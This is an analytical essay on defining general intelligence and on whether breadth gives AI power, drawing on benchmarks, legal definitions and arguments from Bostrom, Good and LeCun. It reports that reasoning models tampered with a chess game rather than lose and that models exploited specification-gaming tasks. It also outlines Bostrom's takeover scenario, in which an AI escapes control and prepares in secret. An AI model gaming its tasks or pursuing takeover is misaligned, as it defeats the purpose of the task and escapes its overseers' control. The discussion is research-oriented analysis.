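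When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

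Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that these were different tests, since only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and that TNW had printed the comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score two months earlier.

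The scores have risen further since. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these among the models of November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The same list gives the original GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches its result with the adapter, so the highest scores here probably come from adapters as well. Inkling 2 Small solves most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games, so one test of learning may not predict another.

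The best models may not yet be general in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not say that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

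This resembles what happened with chess, which seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to. But the evidence is better this time. Unlike Deep Blue, which was given the rules of chess, Astra had to discover the rules of many games, and an equally impressive result in a single game would have shown much less. Astra also invented a compact notation for keeping track of the rules, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own search programs and planners.

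The result also depends on what is counted. Astra used fewer actions than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Counting actions also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began, although priors and experience are part of Chollet's definition. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser quotes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), thinks that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet. That is a reasonable objection when judging how intelligent a system is, but the number of actions is more informative about what a trained system could do in an unfamiliar situation, because the training has already happened.

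### Performing many tasks

The remaining approach is to check what a system can do now. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort AI systems by performance and by generality, and treat autonomy as a separate matter. There are six levels of performance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them as follows:

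- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Level 2, competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, superhuman: better than every human

The levels form a grid with one column for narrow systems and another for general ones, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The grid lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow systems, and Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow systems. The general column at level 5 is for artificial superintelligence, and it was empty in 2023. GPT-4, then the best-known general system, was only at level 1, according to The Decoder.

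So Stockfish and a superintelligence belong on the same row of the grid, where only breadth separates the harmless machine from the feared one. But the grid has just two columns, narrow and general, so it shows little about how broad a system is. AlphaZero's training method mastered three games and Stockfish plays one, yet both count as narrow. Judging whether a system is halfway to being general requires a finer measure.

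People also disagree about where the boundary between the columns lies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. He grants that language models, like chess engines, train on one specific task. But he thinks predicting text is special, because it requires a lot of knowledge about the world and lets people ask for an open-ended set of things. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark. They seem to disagree partly about the models and partly about what "AGI" means, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of what models can do and Goertzel about the quality.

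Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that the field lacks empirical grounding and lists the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already assigned points to such a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities, each worth 10 points, come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human test results.

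| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points come from tests of simple abilities, many of them adapted from tests for people. To earn full marks for storing memories, for instance, a system must remember the gist of a story or film and keep following a user's corrections over time. Stockfish would presumably score zero, even on planning, which is tested as a part of reasoning, because it can't read the questions.

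GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting this zero lowers a model's total by only ten points out of a hundred, and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would solve this problem, but then both models would total zero, and the totals would show no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

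The 57% figure is also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website, so the figure doesn't show how models from late 2026 would score.

Even a current score would not measure superintelligence, because the score for each ability is capped. GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics, and a machine that surpassed every living mathematician would receive the same ten. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words. They also define several other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and might arrive before AGI. Two of these are AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and neither definition requires the breadth of an educated adult.

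### Drawing the line in law

Legislators have to define "general" before researchers agree on what it means. They need a criterion that a company can apply to its own model and a regulator can check.

The European Union's AI Act puts special obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as giving information to the businesses that build on them. In July 2025 the EU's executive explained how it would recognise such a model. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts if it meets two conditions:

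- its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video

A computer performing a million billion operations per second would need about three years to reach the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission's powers to enforce these obligations began in August 2026.

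A chess engine falls outside the definition however much computing power its developers use, because it produces moves rather than language, images or video. This is the right result, but neither condition measures breadth directly. Training compute measures effort. The ability to generate language is a proxy for breadth because, as Agüera y Arcas argues, a machine that handles language well can usually do many other things. The proxy could fail for a system that learned to control any robot in any building but produced only motor commands. Such a system would not meet the second condition, although it might score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure.

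The Commission also imposes extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, whose "systemic risks" include loss of control over the model. These duties apply only to models that already count as general-purpose, so a narrow model would escape them even if it were more dangerous. (Other parts of the AI Act regulate systems according to their use.)

A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would draw a very different line. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable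 of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Stockfish meets neither of the bill's definitions. The first sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's, because it requires a system only to match humans in a broad range of domains, not to far exceed them in virtually all. A system that scored 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which they would call an AGI, would probably qualify as a superintelligence under the bill. The second definition doesn't mention breadth, so it would also apply to a narrow system that managed to disempower humanity. Anyone who thinks only a general system could do that will regard the definition as redundant.

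Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026, Del Schlangen explains that the bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". This means a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers.

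Because one trait is enough, the ban could apply to a narrow system. A program that only searches for faster ways to train neural networks would be about as narrow as Stockfish by any of the measures above, but it would have a listed trait if it greatly accelerated AI research. Including such programs makes some sense, since they could help people build a superintelligence sooner. But many useful tools speed up AI research to some degree, and "greatly" is a vague standard for a crime punishable by prison.

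Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would ban systems for what they might do, not for any harm they have done. He adds that it would outlaw AI that people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the bill prohibits. Schlangen also objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", AI building better AI, which Casar has said he wants to ban, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

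The bill's sponsors openly want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules for it, so they may be glad that the ban reaches today's leading models. The bill's vagueness is harder to defend. According to Sanders and Casar, individuals who violate its prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Someone who wrote the program that speeds up training would have to guess whether the speedup was large enough to make the program illegal. In Europe, the same program would not count as a general-purpose model if it produced only numerical settings.

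## How breadth of ability is supposed to give power

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks a generalist far above a chess engine, but it doesn't explain how a high score would lead to power. People who worry about superintelligence offer several explanations, often without separating them. A broad system could carry out projects that need many skills. It might improve itself, since designing AI would be one of its skills. Or it might change the circumstances of a task instead of just performing it. Any of these explanations could be right without the others. They all draw on the example of humans, who have broader abilities than other animals and also dominate them, though researchers disagree about whether the breadth explains the dominance.

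### Projects that need many skills

A chess game takes one skill. Running a company or winning a war takes many, and being superb at one of them doesn't make up for being hopeless at another. In his 2014 book, Bostrom names six abilities that would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
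- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing computers and money, and again for escaping control
- technology research, for building weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that hacks better than any human would not qualify if the world's security engineers could keep it out by working together.

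Suppose an AI system wants to run on a data centre that nobody else controls. It has to raise the money, persuade people to sell it equipment and work for it, get the engineering right, and keep the plan going for years while others object. The chess engine Stockfish can't attempt any of these steps. If the four steps are independent and all must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A specialist that never fails at three of the steps but succeeds at persuasion only 1% of the time has a 1% chance overall. A generalist with an 80% chance at each step has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

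This calculation assumes that the specialist gets no help with the skills it lacks. If it can hire a negotiator who succeeds 70% of the time, its overall chance rises to 70% and it overtakes the generalist. Human specialists hire this kind of help constantly. In comments on the guide, readers suggested similar routes for machines. For example, an AI with superhuman persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it, and one good at business or hacking could pay for what it lacked.

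One reader worried about an AI that only trades shares and ends up with trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would permanently shut its stock markets before it let one actor become so dominant. This reply may be too confident about how quickly governments would act, but it identifies a real weakness. Opponents only need to cut off one thing if a specialist has a single source of power, and a specialist that relies on hired help needs people to keep cooperating. A broad system that lost access to the markets could earn money some other way, so breadth seems to matter most when people are trying to stop the system.

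Bostrom doesn't think a machine would need all six abilities at the start. In the scenario that *Superintelligence 8* summarizes, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It takes over most of that work, acquires the abilities it lacked, prepares in secret, and only then acts openly. Bostrom also argues that a patient, careful and unified agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only human-level intelligence, or with strength in just a few narrow areas. For a machine with opponents, the scenario relies on self-improvement to supply the missing skills.

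### Machines that design machines

The classic argument that machines could improve themselves comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people. If people designed the first one, it could design a better machine than any person could, and therefore one better than itself. The next machine could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good favored building such a machine, and his abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

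This argument uses breadth only to establish that the machine would be better than people at designing machines. A machine that surpasses people at everything must surpass them at this too. But a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would set off the same process.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument without the concept of intelligence. He assumes that a system with more of some ability G can create systems with proportionately more G, and that people can create a system with more G than they have. He also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in another ability, H, that people care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. He concludes that both will grow explosively if nothing interferes.

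AlphaZero shows why H matters. It improved rapidly at chess by playing against itself, but this did not make it any better at science, business or persuasion. Programming ability is different because programmers can write systems that do other things. Chalmers points out that G need not correlate with H directly, as long as systems with more G are better at *creating* systems with H. A program that only designs AI might never learn to negotiate but could still design a system that negotiates very well.

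The most important assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers. If every later generation is also 10% better than the one before, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as good as the original designers. If the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Someone who saw only the first generation couldn't tell which would happen.

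Chalmers finds the thesis fairly plausible. He says the relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. He thinks the more serious obstacles are that people or machines might choose not to build the next generation, or that a disaster or deliberate efforts to prevent it might stop them.

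Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions have too little support. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double, but it is a thousand times its starting level just before the 18-month mark, when it would become infinite. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into them. Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. A famous 1960 model of world population growth implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. (It is a little over eight billion.)

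The semiconductor example also supports the opposing view. Improvements became much harder to find, yet chips kept doubling in capacity for four decades because the number of researchers grew fast enough to compensate. Machines that design machines would also add to the number of researchers, since people can copy them. Whether the extra research would outpace the extra difficulty is an empirical question that neither Good's logic nor Thorstad's pond analogy can settle. Thorstad's case is strongest against a thousandfold leap within months and weaker against a moderate lead, which might be dangerous enough. Chalmers notes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

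### Changing the game

Either side can force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so nobody can reliably beat a competent player. Once a player has learned to force the draw, more skill at the game doesn't help, and even a superintelligence that could only place marks on the grid would have to settle for a draw. In a real game against a person, though, a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent, because a person can be made to lose in many ways that don't involve the grid. Russell and Norvig's imaginary chess machine also acts outside the official game when it bribes the audience to make noise.

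Yudkowsky thinks of an agent as steering the future towards outcomes it prefers, and calls its ability to hit small, otherwise unlikely targets its optimization power. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (October 2008) proposes measuring intelligence by dividing this power by the resources the agent uses. "Cross-domain" means that the agent can steer outcomes in many different settings. Deep Blue could steer a chess game towards a win, but it couldn't steer anything else.

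A contest between a person and a tiger illustrates the advantage. The tiger is very good at chasing and fighting, so a person who punches it will lose. A person who leaves out poisoned meat has a much better chance, because the tiger has no idea that food can be a weapon. The person wins by moving the contest to a domain where the tiger can't compete, without becoming a better fighter.

Yudkowsky's definition risks confusing intelligence with wealth and political power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who gets what he wants isn't necessarily clever. Yudkowsky tries to correct for this by dividing by resources, but money, time, computer chips and allies have no common unit. The definition is therefore more useful as a way of thinking about breadth than as a measurement.

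How a system acquired its breadth also matters. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes systems that do well at many tasks because developers optimized them for each one from systems that can understand a new task with little or no specific training, by generalizing from earlier experience. A system of the first kind might have thousands of skills, but only ones its developers had thought to train. Nobody trains systems to sabotage tic-tac-toe opponents or take over a civilization, and no such takeover has ever happened in a form that a machine could practise on. A system that did either would have to generalize. A system with many trained skills may therefore be less worrying than one with fewer skills that is good at unfamiliar problems.

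Language models have already tampered with chess games on a small scale. In 2025 Palisade Research told several of them to beat Stockfish. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have this training, tried this only after a hint that normal play would fail. The paper attributes the behaviour to a conflict between the models' instructions to win and a position they could no longer win by legal moves.

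The models had little chance of beating Stockfish at chess, but they could act on the computer that ran the game, while Stockfish could only make moves. This is a small example of the advantage of a wider action space. Outwitting people who are trying to resist would be much harder, because the researchers had given the models access to the game and Stockfish could not detect interference. Some models may also have taken the instruction to win too literally, and might have played normally if told that only a fair win counted.

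The behaviour isn't peculiar to chess. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something that the designers did not intend. They used eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. Every model they tested exploited the tasks at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest rates, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, made the behaviour substantially more common when developers used it to train reasoning. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning had only a weak effect. This suggests that training a model to succeed does more to produce such behaviour than letting it think for longer, so breadth may not be the whole explanation.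 (Whether danger also requires goals and agency is a separate issue.)

### Why general agents need a model of the world

To exploit a task's surroundings on purpose, a system needs some way of predicting how they will respond, which AI researchers call a world model. Stockfish has one for chess because programmers wrote the rules into it, but it has none for the room where the game is played. Would a more general system have to learn a model of its surroundings?

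Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proved that it would, given these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, sooner or later.
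- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below a perfect agent's. If a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The proof requires nothing else of the agent. It might be a neural network or a huge table of rules, and it need not have been trained to predict anything.

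The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets and watching which side it takes. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 70% of the time, and somebody wants to discover this probability from the robot's behaviour alone. They give the robot the goal of pulling the lever ten times and having the hatch open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot first presses one of two buttons to commit itself to one of these options.

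A capable robot will bet on "more than 2" if r is 2 and on "at most 9" if r is 9, so it must switch somewhere in between. At r = 6 it still bets on "more than 6", which has a chance of about 65%. At r = 7 it switches to "at most 7", which has a chance of about 62%. The switch shows that the hatch opens roughly seven times in ten. A hundred pulls would give a more precise answer, and repeating the procedure for every state and action would produce a complete table of what leads to what. Since all this information can be recovered from the robot's choices, the robot must already have contained it.

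An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues proved that if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.02 when n is 1,001. So the longer the sequences of sub-goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its world model must be, even if the agent often fails. With δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is still at most 0.1.

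When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state only has to know which action is most likely to work, so the missing limit isn't just a gap in their method. If pulling the lever opens the hatch 70% of the time and kicking it works 20% of the time, the agent should pull the lever, and the same is true if the figures are 51% and 50%, or 3% and 1%. Its behaviour is the same in every case, so nobody can recover the probabilities from it, and the agent never needed to learn them. For longer sequences, the agent has to weigh one uncertain plan against another, which requires knowing how likely each step is to work.

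Richens and colleagues also tested whether the result holds for agents that don't meet its assumptions. They trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and to agents that can handle a smaller range of goals.

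The theorem helps to explain why breadth might make a machine harder to confine. An agent that can reach many different goals on a chessboard must contain a model of the chessboard, and one that can do the same in an office must contain a model of the office, including its doors, people and power cables. Omohundro's chess robot needs this knowledge of its surroundings, which Stockfish lacks, and on this account nobody has to add it deliberately.

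The result has limits that matter for the off switch. It applies only if the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a permanent shutdown because the agent cannot undo it. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose pulling the lever has a one in a thousand chance of tripping a fuse and turning the robot off until somebody resets it. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is nearly five times as large as that probability, so the robot could behave as though the fuse never trips. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. The agent might not use that model to plan.

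They also draw a less alarming conclusion. If general agents must learn how the world works, building one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of a world that is complicated, open-ended and often unpredictable. Where nobody can learn such a model, no agent can guarantee success at long sequences of goals, however intelligent it is.

### Why humans dominate

These arguments are about what a machine with broad abilities could do. The main evidence that breadth has ever given anyone power comes from a single species, humans. Bostrom thinks their small mental advantage over other animals was enough to make them dominant.

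In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis objects that this ignores most of the history of brains. Brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the step that produced them, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence's relation to humans to be like a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule them.

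A defender of Bostrom can answer that humans gained power by crossing a threshold, when their brains made something possible that hadn't been possible before. This is plausible, but it means that power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence, and a machine well above the human level might not cross another threshold. Whether it would depends largely on what the human threshold was.

In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (*Science*, 2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested one possibility by giving the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who were too young for school or reading. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. In one social task, described in *Higher social skills are distinctly human,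 toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), an experimenter showed the children and apes how to get a reward out of a tube. The children copied the experimenter, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes. They think these skills let children acquire everything their group knows. If they are right, Bostrom's premise is wrong or at least badly incomplete, because people dominate through a specific ability to share knowledge.

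According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the chimpanzees in these tests were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adults of the two species have equal general ability. The social skills may also be less specialized than they look. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis that traces them to the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can move around and explore alone, but human babies can't, so they spend their time watching the people who look after them. On that hypothesis, part of the difference in social skills comes from what each species has the chance to learn.

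The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others credit accumulated culture, the tools, techniques and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes this as one of two leading explanations for why the human brain roughly tripled in size over the past few million years. The other is that people needed larger brains to outmanoeuvre one another. Bostrom says that better mental faculties allowed people to pass on more culture. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why general intelligence should get the credit, when the important change may have been in how people stored and communicated information. Another points out that humans had few of their present powers 20,000 years ago and have gained the rest without any great change in their brains. A third replies that even prehistoric humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees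 never did.

If culture is the explanation, a brilliant machine working alone might achieve much less than the comparison with gorillas suggests. The first of two good replies is that culture seems to need general learning. A child who learns to make clothes, read tracks and follow the rules of marriage is learning about very different things, and has to understand them well enough to use them in situations the teacher never mentioned. Some evidence from orangutans also suggests that social and individual learning go together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where the wild animals are sociable, with zoo orangutans from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatran animals were better at solving problems, as one would expect if evolving to learn from others also improves the ability to learn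 alone. A comparison of two species is weak evidence, but it counts against treating the two abilities as entirely separate.

The other reply is that machines can have culture too. Language models already learn from a huge written record of what people know. People need many years to pass on part of their knowledge to a child, whereas copying a machine passes on everything at once. If sharing knowledge made humans powerful, machines that share it faster and more completely should worry Bostrom's readers at least as much as individually brilliant machines. But machines would not so easily inherit the trust and institutions that let billions of people work together.

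In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that humans are dominant but doubts that general intelligence is a successful long-term strategy. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid killed about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies, flexible diets and burrowing helped animals survive, but intelligence apparently didn't. A study Klotz cites found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly.

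Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Being able to understand and change the world at a deep level also means being able to damage it in ways nobody foresees. Klotz concludes that even an AI with exactly the values its designers wanted would have the same problem.

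This objection to the premise about human dominance fails because a species can last a long time without having power over others. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted most other species, but their survival now depends partly on what humans do to their beaches. Klotz's evidence about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases supports the premise, since only a very powerful species could threaten itself in these ways. Cyanobacteria are a harder case for Bostrom. As Klotz mentions, without any intelligence, these microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen and changed the conditions of life for everything that came after them.

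## Whether general intelligence exists at all

Bostrom and most of his critics assume that people have general intelligence, and disagree about how much it explains. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the assumption. In a December 2025 podcast interview, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to people. If he is right, the usual explanation for why chess engines are harmless contrasts them with a kind of intelligence that doesn't exist.

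### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun's main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because the brain doesn't have enough memory to explore a large tree of moves. Demis Hassabis answered on X, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would do well in every environment, while a general one, as Hassabis uses the word, only needs a design that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He added that humans may not play chess perfectly, but it is amazing that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

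LeCun and three co-authors set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult, and people admire him because they compare him with other people, who are bad at the game. They think we judge our own generality in the same way. We define "general" as the range of things that humans can do, and then hold up humans as the model of it. We also feel as though we have no blind spots because we can't see them.

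They also reply to Hassabis that even if the brain could in theory learn anything computable, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. This is true. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts must cover 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. A typical rule of this kind has no pattern, so the only way to learn it is to memorize about a billion separate answers. Nobody could do that for even one such rule, and there are 2^(2^30) of them.

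Hassabis's criterion also seems too weak. The laptop that runs Stockfish could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, but that doesn't make it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has, and Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from.

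The Carlsen example is less damaging to general intelligence than it looks. Generality is about how many tasks humans can do, so a human can lose to a specialist at the specialist's only skill and still be a generalist. Hassabis's point about invention is also a good one. Humans can't echolocate as bats do, but they built sonar, as well as the program that beats Carlsen. They were aware of these particular blind spots and found ways around them, which no bat or chess engine has done.

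### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no learning or optimization method is best for every problem. More exactly, for learning, all methods have the same average success on cases they haven't seen if every possible problem counts equally.

A very small world is enough to show why. Suppose there are two inputs, a and b, and each has an output of 0 or 1. There are four possible functions. A learner sees the output for a and has to guess the output for b, and there are four fixed rules it could follow:

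| Output for a | Output for b | "Same as a" | "Opposite of a" | "Always 0" | "Always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule predicts the output at b correctly for exactly two of the four functions, because whatever the output at a, two functions fit it and they give different outputs at b. More data doesn't help. With ten inputs there are 1,024 functions, and after a learner has seen nine outputs, two functions still fit and give different outputs for the tenth input.

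The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting all possible functions equally, and in the real world some are more likely than others. Suppose a and b usually match in some environment, so the first and last functions each have a probability of 0.45 and the other two have 0.05 each. "Same as a" is then right 90% of the time and "opposite of a" only 10%. Real environments have many regularities like this. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and objects that were heavy yesterday are heavy today.

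Such regularity is extremely rare among all the possibilities. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions. Yet people routinely compress photographs, music and text to a fraction of their size. A system that learns the world's common regularities can therefore be competent across a wide range of real problems, though it would do no better than chance on problems without patterns. Legg and Hutter's extra weight for simple environments is one way to make the assumption of regularity explicit.

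If the no free lunch theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also rule out differences in breadth that nobody doubts. Averaged over all possible functions, a person learns no better than a program that always guesses 0. A scientist and a chess engine are also equal on this average, so the theorem can't be used to decide whether the difference between them matters.

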